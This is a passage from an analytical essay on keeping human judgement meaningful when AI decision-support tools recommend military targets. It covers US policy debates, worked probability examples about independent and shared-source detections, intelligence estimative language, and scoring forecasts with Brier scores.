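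The directive does not set a level of judgement or a minimum time for it. American officials have long argued that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgement when they decide where, when and how to use a weapon, without controlling every shot. At talks in Geneva in March 2026, several states wanted a binding requirement for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but the United States again refused to accept fixed thresholds, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains. The Cove, an Australian Army website, identifies three different policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners, so allies in the same operation may apply different standards to the same target.

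A flexible standard makes sense for a gun that must stop an incoming missile within seconds, but it is less helpful to an officer who has 18 seconds for each flag and wants to know whether that is enough.

The directive does not cover decision support. It would apply to a missile that used the launcher detector to choose its own target, but it does not apply when the detector shows its flag to an officer who then orders a battery to fire, even if the officer approves every flag. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think decision-support systems have attracted little scrutiny because policymakers wrongly presume that the systems leave human judgement intact.

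The 2023 version was still in effect in May 2026. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that President Trump ordered an update, which some Democrats feared would weaken human control. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House subcommittee proposal that would cover software for planning, developing targets, choosing weapons and recommending attacks. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome the steps members of Congress are taking but see important gaps in the protection of civilians.

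A bipartisan bill would require human oversight or approval whenever the armed forces use an AI-enabled weapon intending to kill. Commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This fits the evidence that a reviewer helps most by adding independent information. But the source would also have to be recent. At Minab the error came from a conventional database, so staff could have confirmed the target by looking up the same wrong label.

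A Pentagon official, asked about the legal limits on AI in war, told Lyngaas that a human operator is always in the loop when the armed forces use autonomous capabilities, and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. Witnesses at the Lantos Commission's hearing on 16 September 2026 argued that an approval button does not show that a person is in control. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough.

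The two sides are partly answering different questions. Officials are describing who has the authority to strike and who answers for the result, while the witnesses are asking whether that person has enough information and time to refuse a bad target. Hegseth could be right that a person approved every strike, and the witnesses could also be right that some of those approvals involved little judgement.

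The legality of a strike also depends on more than whether a person approved it. Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of a strike such as the one at Minab would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI output. Reasonable reliance is harder to show if nobody has tested the software properly. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting such systems faster than they can test them.

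### Making the judgement in advance

One response to the shortage of time is to make judgements before the targets arrive. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that it is too late for meaningful control once software prompts a person to approve a particular strike, so people have to make their choices earlier. This approach relies on Goldfarb and Lindsay's exception for judgement that people can specify in advance. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) accepts the same principle and raises the question of which missions still need approval in real time and which can lawfully run within limits a commander has set beforehand.

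For example, a headquarters could forbid any strike on a building unless staff have examined a picture of it taken in the past 90 days. Suppose 20 people spend two ten-hour days working out such rules. Their 400 hours of thought amount to 24 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, and software can then apply the rules in seconds. If the number of targets doubles, the software still applies every rule to each one, whereas seven officers reviewing flags would have half as long for each flag.

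A rule about recent pictures might well have stopped the strike at Minab until someone had looked again. But it would have worked only if staff could not override it. If CNN's sources are right, officials were already ignoring alerts with much the same purpose.

Rules also cover only the situations that the people writing them foresaw. The War on the Rocks article describes a hypothetical enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also in secret talks about a ceasefire. He is about to move, and nobody knows where he is going. Killing him would almost certainly end the talks. Someone has to decide how much the talks matter, because a rule about the age of satellite pictures doesn't help here, and a general rule against striking negotiators could protect people who were only pretending to negotiate.

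### Spending the saved time on review

Another reply is that faster software can leave people with more time for each target. Suppose a staff of 20 works ten hours a day, which gives it 12,000 minutes. Without the software, each target takes 25 minutes of moving data between systems and 5 minutes of judging, so the staff handles 400 a day. If software cuts the clerical work to one minute, a commander could choose any of these (the figures are again invented):

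| Targets a day | Clerical work for each | Judging each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1 minute | 11 minutes |
| 400 | 1 minute | 29 minutes |

The staff could handle two and a half times as many targets as before and still spend more than twice as long judging each one. Speed and careful review therefore conflict less than critics sometimes suggest. But a commander has to choose to split the gain between more targets and longer review. According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, urgency and staff cuts worked against this before the attack on Iran.

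Software can also help people decide where to spend their time. The War on the Rocks article proposes using AI as a "red team" that keeps testing recommended targets for legal, ethical and strategic problems. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies.

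Suppose 20 of 1,000 nominated targets are wrong, and an automatic check marks 16 of these and 84 correct ones as doubtful. Twenty people with an hour each could then give every doubtful target 12 minutes, instead of giving all 1,000 targets 72 seconds. The other 4 mistakes would be among the 900 targets that nobody examined closely. Staff could miss many more mistakes if the check uses the same outdated database as the program that nominated the targets, or if automation bias leads them to treat an unmarked target as correct. The article acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning may take up much of the time that the machine saved.

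A force could also accept fewer strikes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends a legal minimum decision time for autonomous lethal attacks. A similar rule for decision support would cap the number of targets. If each target needed at least ten minutes, 20 people working ten hours a day could approve at most 1,200 a day. The Small Wars Journal article objects that restraint that only makes American forces slower and more vulnerable may lead to more harm, especially if an enemy does not accept the same limits.

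That objection is strongest for targets that move or are about to attack. If a launcher will drive away in 15 minutes, a long review may let it escape and fire on a town. The objection is much weaker for a building that has been in a database for years. American planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which is a reason to strike many places at once. But staff could have checked those places beforehand or left the doubtful ones off the first day's list.

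## How commanders and staffs can keep questioning predictions

Extra time for review only helps if people know what to ask. A headquarters can settle some questions before an operation, ask others about each important prediction as it arrives, and compare the predictions with events afterwards. These steps come from decision arithmetic, the rules of American intelligence agencies, civilian experiments and a few military exercises. Some have much better support than others.

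| Stage | Step | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Agree on a question that events can answer | US intelligence standard |
| Before | Set the action threshold | Arithmetic, not trials |
| Before | List the conditions in which developers tested the system | Pentagon rules for weapons, failures after context shifts |
| Before | Decide who may override it | Reasoning about incentives, not trials |
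| During | Record a human estimate first | Small civilian experiments, one wargame |
| During | Ask what data the prediction rests on and what would change it | Probability theory, US intelligence standard, past failures |
| During | State uncertainty in numbers | Experiments with readers and forecasters |
| After | Score the forecasts | Practice in weather forecasting and intelligence |
| After | Revise trust in the system | Arithmetic and untried proposals |

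### Before: agreeing on the terms

"Will at least one enemy battalion cross the river before 06:00 on Thursday?" is a better question than "Will the enemy attack soon?", because almost any result is compatible with either answer to the second. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive for American intelligence agencies usually known as ICD 203, requires analysts to state clearly the likelihood, timing and nature of what they expect, so that others can later assess their accuracy. It also forbids them to avoid hard judgements for fear of being wrong.

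Some questions cannot be handled this way. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, uses the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle has a right answer that more data can bring people closer to, while a mystery may have no answer that anyone could recognise as correct. Whether a vehicle is a launcher is a puzzle, but an enemy commander's intentions are usually a mystery. When nobody can score an answer to a question like "What does the enemy want?", a staff can often ask a narrower one that can be scored, such as "Will the brigade's bridging equipment leave the depot by noon?"

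The staff should also set the action threshold before anyone sees a probability, because an officer who already wants to fire may decide that any probability is high enough. If the commander considers hitting an ordinary vehicle nine times as bad as missing a launcher, the threshold for firing is 90%. The threshold for sending a second drone is 10%. The commander may later have good reason to change either figure, for instance if launchers begin firing on a town, but the change will be visible and somebody will have to explain it.

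The next item is the system's tested scope, meaning the terrain, season, sensors and types of target on which someone other than the seller measured its error rates. Siegel, writing for the trade site Warrior Maven, summarises the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as requiring fresh senior approval after substantial changes to an approved system's algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. The directive doesn't apply to decision support, but a headquarters could use the same list. If developers tested the launcher detector in a desert, using it over farmland would count as a change of environment, and a new type of camouflage would count as a change in countermeasures.

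*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) also recommends that planners make a model fail during their own training, before they use it in operations. An officer who has watched the detector label a harvester as a launcher has seen one way it fails, which an accuracy figure doesn't show.

Finally, the staff needs to know who may override the system. Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, imagines armed forces censuring some commanders for ignoring the official analytics and dismissing others for failing to override them. An officer who expects punishment for only one of these mistakes will tend to make the other. Under one possible rule, any duty officer may halt a strike by logging a reason, but only the commander may order one below the threshold or outside the tested scope. The best reasons for overriding the system are information it lacks and knowledge of a specific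 weakness in it. A real launcher may escape when a strike is halted, so the log should cover those decisions too.

### During: writing down an estimate first

On 18 July 2025, a team at the US Army War College played a wargame set in the Pacific. The team could use Donovan, a Scale AI assistant that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had at first discouraged the team from using it, but the players asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this thirty minutes into play, yet one member still deferred to the assistant, saying "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the delay in changing the plan nearly made the team lose the game.

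They attribute the delay to automation bias and to anchoring, in which the first number or plan people see biases their later thinking towards it. They rightly describe their evidence as anecdotal, since no comparison team worked without the assistant. A bad first plan from a respected colonel might have anchored the players just as firmly. The most useful detail may be that the organisers had already made the team wait, because waiting doesn't help much if people have nothing of their own to compare with the answer.

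Wilcox and Metcalf advise people to think about a problem before they put it to generative AI. Writing down an estimate first is a stricter version of this advice, and civilian experiments give it some support. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the tool's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 people a task about the nutritional content of meals. Some designs forced people to think, for example by asking for their own answer first. These reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's advice and an explanation, but people disliked the designs that worked best.

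Recording an estimate makes people more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. If the machine is much more accurate than the officer, independence may lead the officer to reject good predictions. The written estimate is still useful because the staff can combine it with the machine's prediction and later check which was better.

A separate estimate may also have the same gap as the machine's. On 1 July 2025, students on a basic course for US Army strategists drafted policy for a crisis that began with a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor their AI assistant mentioned Taiwan. The facilitator noticed, and remarked that proposals had been leaving Taiwan out since it stopped being a popular news topic. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot do abduction, much as Hunter and Bowen argued about earlier machine learning. The exercise can't support so broad a conclusion,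 because it used only one model, which has since been superseded, and the students missed Taiwan too. But the facilitator had seen earlier classes, which suggests that a headquarters could show its estimate to someone who has worked on similar problems elsewhere and ask what is missing.

### Two flags from one picture

After the numbers, the most important thing to ask about is the data behind them. One flag from the launcher detector means a 32% chance that the vehicle is a launcher. Suppose the army has a second detector with the same error rates, and that the two are independent: among launchers, and among ordinary vehicles, an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely. Of the 45 launchers that the first detector flagged, the second flags 90%, or 40.5 on average. Of the 95 other vehicles, it flags 10%, or 9.5. A vehicle with both flags is therefore a launcher with probability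 40.5 in 50, or 81%. A third independent detector continues the pattern:

| Independent flags | Launchers | Other vehicles | Probability of a launcher | Above the 90% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 45 | 95 | 32% | No |
| Two | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% | No |
| Three | 36.5 | 0.95 | 97% | Yes |

A flag is nine times as common among launchers as among other vehicles, so each independent flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by nine. Those odds start at 5 to 95 and rise to 45 to 95 after one flag, 405 to 95 after two and 3,645 to 95 after three. The commander should hold fire until the third flag, and then fire if the rules of engagement allow it. This rule misses about 14 of the original 50 launchers, which never get flagged three times.

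Now suppose the second detector reads the same outdated record as the first, such as a picture taken last week, and processes it in the same way. It flags the same 140 vehicles, of which 45 are launchers, so the probability that a flagged vehicle is a launcher stays at 32%. A third program that reads the record doesn't change the probability either. Staff who treat the three flags as independent are double counting. They will calculate 97% and fire, and about two in three of their strikes will hit the wrong vehicle.

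Partial copying is nearly as bad. If the second detector repeats the first one's answer half the time and assesses the vehicle independently otherwise, it will confirm 95% of the first detector's correct flags and 55% of its false ones. A vehicle flagged by both then has only a 45% chance of being a launcher.

Double counting is easy to miss when reports pass through several offices. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost 100 reports about mobile biological weapons laboratories that came from a single Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. He had invented the laboratories. A reader who counted the reports without checking their source would have thought the evidence was much stronger than it was.

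Staffs can check a prediction by tracing it back to its original observation and asking who made that observation, with what sensor and when. ODNI requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including how old they are, whether they are still current and whether an enemy may be trying to deceive. Analysts must also separate information from assumptions and explain what would follow if an assumption proved wrong. A staff could require the same of software. If a system can't trace its answer to its data, it is safest to assume that the answer adds nothing to the sources already in use.

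Under the American standard, analysts should also, where appropriate, name indicators that would change a judgement if detected. Trying to name them is a good test of whether a prediction rests on evidence, and in simple cases a staff can calculate how much an indicator would change the estimate. A vehicle with two independent flags has an 81% chance of being a launcher. If a third detector also flags it, the chance rises to 97%; if not, it falls to 32%. The chance of a third flag is about 75% (0.81 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.1). Another look is therefore likely to change the decision, and is worth waiting for unless the vehicle is about to leave. If no observation available in time could move the estimate across the threshold, the staff should stop collecting data and decide.

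### What "very likely" means to different readers

The person who acts on a prediction also has to understand it as the person who made it intended. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote America's national intelligence estimates, began *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) with an officer briefing on a reconnaissance flight. The officer said that there was a new airfield at a certain place, that it was "almost certainly" military, and that the terrain would make the runways easy to lengthen. The first statement is close to a plain fact, but the second expresses a probability, and listeners have to guess how high a probability the officer means.

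Kent knew how badly people could guess the odds behind a phrase. In 1951 his office called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent had in mind a chance of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. Ten years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The person who wrote the phrase meant odds of about three to one against.

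Military readers also disagree about what expressions of probability mean. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) describes a test of 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. They broadly agreed on the meaning of "better than even", but gave widely different percentages for most other phrases.

American agencies have tried several remedies. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment with percentages in two of its main product lines. ODNI settled on words tied to ranges, with two permitted sets of terms:

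| Term | Alternative | Range | Launcher example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | A vehicle without a flag (0.6%) falls just below |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | One flag (32%) |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | Two independent flags (81%) |
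| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | Three independent flags (97%) |

This is better than leaving each writer to choose, but it isn't enough for a commander with a threshold. The 90% threshold for firing lies inside the "very likely" band, so a commander told that a vehicle is "very likely" a launcher can't tell whether the threshold has been met. The 10% threshold for sending a drone lies inside the "very unlikely" band, so someone who hears that phrase may well leave the drone on the ground even if the probability is above 10%.

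Readers also tend to ignore the official meanings. In *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people statements that used the American terms. Without guidance, an average of 32% of people's interpretations matched the official meanings. Letting them open a table of definitions, or see it by moving the mouse over the word, made little difference. Printing the range in brackets after each phrase raised the average to 66%. Adding the ranges takes almost no effort, but a third of the interpretations were still wrong.

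*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), by Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, tested how coarser probability scales affect accuracy, using 888,328 forecasts about world politics. Rounding the forecasts to the bands in common use, including the official American ones, consistently made them less accurate, so some of the detail that the bands discard was evidently real knowledge. This is evidence against the common objection that numerical probabilities are more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. But some would make the bands coarser still. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion article by a former analyst, proposes four bands instead of seven, partly because analysts find fine distinctions hard to make.

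Critics of numerical predictions rightly fear figures that have no support. ODNI addresses this by separating likelihood from confidence, which refers to the quality of the evidence and reasoning. It forbids analysts to express both in the same sentence. A staff officer might write, "There is a 70% chance that the brigade will cross tonight. Our confidence is low, because we have one source on the far bank." The commander then knows both the odds and how easily they might change. The rule is just as useful for percentages displayed by software.

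### After: scoring the forecasts

Once forecasts have numbers and deadlines, anyone can score them. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. With p for the stated probability and o for the outcome (1 or 0), it is:

**Brier score = average of (p − o)²**

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Saying 50% every time always scores 0.25. Suppose that a system gave 20 events an 80% chance and that 12 of them happened:

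| Forecast for all 20 events | Each of the 12 that happened | Each of the 8 that didn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The 80% forecasts scored worse than a shrug. They would have scored 0.24 had they been 60%, and no other single figure would have done better. In general, if a share q of the events happen and the forecast is always p, the score is:

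**(p − q)² + q × (1 − q)**

The first part is the penalty for poor calibration, here 0.2², or 0.04. The second part, 0.24, remains even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster who can't tell the 20 events apart. Because the first part is smallest when p equals q, forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe, and exaggerating to sound decisive makes it worse.

Scores for different sets of questions aren't comparable, so the staff should compare a program's score with that of a simple baseline on the same cases. In the launcher example, a baseline that printed "5%" beside all 1,000 vehicles would score 0.0475. That is far better than 0.24, but only because ordinary vehicles are so common that the question is easy. If the detector printed 32% for flagged vehicles and 0.6% for the others, it would score about 0.0355, a quarter less error than the baseline.

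Intelligence organisations can keep such records. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at separating events that happened from those that didn't. Their main fault was too much caution, whereas the NATO-wide survey found overconfidence. Adjusting the forecasts to correct for the caution made them better calibrated. Without such records, a headquarters would not know whether to make its forecasts more or less confident.

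Suppose a system gives each of 20 events an 80% chance, and only 12 happen. If its 80% forecasts were calibrated and the events were independent, 12 or fewer would happen only about 3% of the time. If all 20 forecasts rested on the same mistaken view of the enemy, however, the eight misses would be closer to one failure than to eight. To decide how far to adjust their trust, the staff can pool this record with the developer's tests. If 16 of 20 similar events happened in those tests, the combined record is 28 out of 40, so the staff might read the next "80%" as about 70%. If conditions have changed since the tests, the recent events should count for more.

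Staffs should keep a separate record for each task and setting, because a detector that fails on farmland may still be excellent in the desert. The record should also include the human estimates made at the start of the routine, because a staff that scores only the machine may abandon it for officers who are worse. In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) recommends after-action reports on where AI choices worked or failed. The same reports could cover the occasions when people overrode the system. ODNI expects analysts to explain what new information or reasoning led them to change an estimate, which would help a staff tell whether it had learned something or its estimates had shifted without good reason.

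### Pfaff's case for judging the whole system

Pfaff doubts that a commander can decide what to trust from a record of accuracy. He would judge the people, software, data and procedures as a whole, because he thinks a headquarters spreads its thinking across all of them. In his opening example, the software's error rate would describe only part of the process. The software detects that some armoured vehicles have spread out too widely for defence but too irregularly for an attack. Soldiers suspect a feint, or a screen for something valuable such as air defences. They direct the software to search for radio signals and supply movements that would support either explanation, and it revises its assessment as reports arrive.

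Pfaff's shorter article, *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), accepts past accuracy as a reasonable basis for trusting software that classifies vehicles, because people can check its labels and retrain it. He thinks it is a poor basis for trusting plans or estimates of enemy intent. A plan that failed may have been the best one available, while a plan that succeeded may have rested on a coincidence in the data. He therefore asks how well the whole system "fits" its environment, and proposes measures of three kinds:

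| Kind of fit | What staffs would assess | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Whether the picture is accurate and people can use it | Fidelity, efficiency, flexibility, detection of anomalies, display of uncertainty, intelligibility |
| Inference | Whether the explanations are good enough to act on | Plausibility, coherence, match with the present context, value for action |
| Output and adaptation | Whether decisions are sound and improve with feedback | Quality of output, response to feedback, capacity to reconsider goals and plans |

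To assess plausibility, officers would list competing explanations, including that nothing unusual is happening, and score how well each accounts for the evidence. To assess "value for action", they would combine the other measures of inference and compare the result with the commander's action threshold. Staffs would rescore everything in each decision cycle and watch the trend to notice when their understanding had begun to diverge from events.

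Pfaff ends with four recommendations. Buyers should evaluate how well systems fit human reasoning and the operation, as well as how accurate they are. Operators, developers and the institutions above them should recalibrate the systems together and continuously. Designs should mark the points where a person must intervene. The armed forces should turn this idea of fit into a standard they can use to evaluate systems.

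Pfaff proposes these measures but reports no trial in which staffs who used them made better decisions. Several would also need safeguards. For example, he adopts "cognitive resonance", a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely a system's recommendations match the user's preferences and expectations. A system that only recommended what its commander already preferred and expected would score close to 1. The score could therefore encourage commanders to trust output because it agrees with their experience, which Pfaff himself warns can reinforce bias.

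He suggests judging anomaly detection by the F1 score, a common measure in machine learning. The score is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of that doubled number and all the errors. The launcher detector scores 90 ÷ (90 + 95 + 5), or 0.47. The formula gives a wrong flag and a missed launcher equal weight, so a commander who considers one nine times worse than the other should not use it to choose a detector.

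Pfaff also wants armed forces to link strategic, operational and tactical data, so that new information in one place updates the others. Such links could have corrected many outdated records. They would also make agreement between two headquarters weaker evidence that their conclusion is right, because both may have read the same entry. Pfaff acknowledges that weak assumptions can spread quickly through a badly designed system.

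Pfaff's contrast between classification and forecasting is too sharp. Nobody can verify a forecast of an enemy's move in advance. Meteorologists can't verify tomorrow's forecast in advance either, but they earn trust by being right at the stated rate over many days. The same method works for military forecasts if there are enough of them and somebody checks whether they came true. Pfaff's argument is stronger for plans, because nobody finds out what would have happened under the plan the commander rejected. For plans, a structured look at the reasoning may be the best evidence available.

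### Predictions in advice to politicians

Commanders and staffs also pass predictions up to ministers and presidents who had no part in making them. The political scientist Eliot Cohen calls the exchange between civilian leaders and their commanders an "unequal dialogue", because both sides speak frankly but the civilians have the last word. Echevarria fears that AI could reverse the inequality even if no law changes.

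Echevarria argues that military advice has so far been opinion based on experience, which civilians could dispute. In 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told senators that stabilising Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. The Pentagon's civilian leaders dismissed the figure, and Paul Wolfowitz called it "wildly off the mark". Echevarria suggests that they would have found it harder to dismiss if analysis of many past occupations had backed it. A politician who overrules such analysis and proves wrong will face serious consequences, so politicians may start to defer in practice while keeping their formal authority. They could buy rival analytics from a private company, but that company would then become a third party to the dialogue between politicians and the military.

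Echevarria calls this speculation, and one of its premises looks weak. He expects analytics to become reliably better than human judgement, but past cases that could help predict how many troops are needed to pacify a country are few and dissimilar. He also notes that some research disputes Shinseki's estimate. However, politicians might defer to a precise-looking figure whether or not it was reliable.

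A routine that separates estimating probabilities from setting thresholds would help here. The armed forces can estimate the chance that a given number of troops will keep violence below a stated level. Elected leaders should decide what level is tolerable and what risk of failure is worth running, and they can accept the estimate and still refuse the plan. A minister who knows that only 12 of the last 20 "80%" forecasts came true can also use that record to question the next one, instead of simply trusting or suspecting it.

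### Time, box-ticking and missing results

One objection to questioning predictions is that it takes too long. COA-GPT, the experimental planning tool, is meant to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. A staff that spends an hour discussing the tool's output loses much of that benefit.

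Most of the routine happens before or after the operation. The written estimate is the step most likely to cause delay, but Fogliato and colleagues found that it did not lengthen the time their radiologists spent on the task. If software produces a plan in one minute instead of 19, a staff could spend two minutes writing down what it expects and still save 16. Officers needn't write an estimate for each of the 140 flags. They could label 14 randomly chosen pictures without seeing the detector's answers, which would be enough to show a large change in its performance but not a small one. When a missile is incoming, there is no time for the middle stage, and people have to rely on what they decided beforehand.

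Box-ticking is harder to prevent. The former analyst in The Cipher Brief wrote and edited thousands of assessments and recalls that only a tiny percentage used the official probability scale. This is one person's recollection, but the analysts were professionals with a mandatory standard and annual training in it. Warnings are unlikely to work better. DVIDS's *LANPAC 2026* (2026) reports that a speaker at a conference on land forces in the Pacific said soldiers can't be "over-reliant" on AI, but that advice gives a tired officer nothing specific to do.

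Commanders can look for signs that staff are only ticking boxes, such as "independent" estimates that match the machine's almost exactly, rare overrides, and logged reasons that repeat one another. They can also test the reviewers directly. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage to see whether screeners notice. A headquarters could do the same with old pictures of vehicles it has already identified, as long as it keeps the test images out of any queue that leads to a real strike.

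Suppose officers review 20 wrong flags and 20 right ones, and overturn 12 of the wrong flags and 3 of the right ones. They are then four times as likely to overturn a wrong flag as a right one. This ratio of 4 is far above the 0.47 at which reviewing flags starts to reduce errors, but slightly below the 4.3 they would need if missing a launcher were nine times as bad as hitting an ordinary vehicle. A test of 40 pictures is too small to show whether the officers' true ratio is above or below 4.3, but it would reveal a reviewer who approves everything.

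The most serious difficulty is that a staff may never learn whether the predictions were right. If a battery fires only on vehicles with three independent flags, and patrols inspect only the wrecks, the record will cover only the group in which 97% are launchers. The staff could instead send a drone or a patrol to 20 of the 140 flagged vehicles, chosen at random. This sample would usually include between 3 and 10 launchers, which is enough to tell a rate of 32% from the "90%" on the screen. Missed launchers are much harder to measure because they make up only 5 of the 860 unflagged vehicles. A random inspection of 20 unflagged vehicles has about an 11% chance of finding even one.

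Acting on a forecast can remove the evidence of whether it was right. A staff might give an 80% chance of an attack at the north bridge, and the commander might reinforce the bridge. If no attack comes, the forecast may have been wrong, or the enemy may have seen the reinforcements and changed its mind. The staff can reduce this problem by also forecasting things that its own response won't affect, such as whether the enemy's fuel convoy will arrive before dark. If those forecasts score well, the commander has some reason to trust the same people and software about the bridge, though they could still be poor at predicting attacks.
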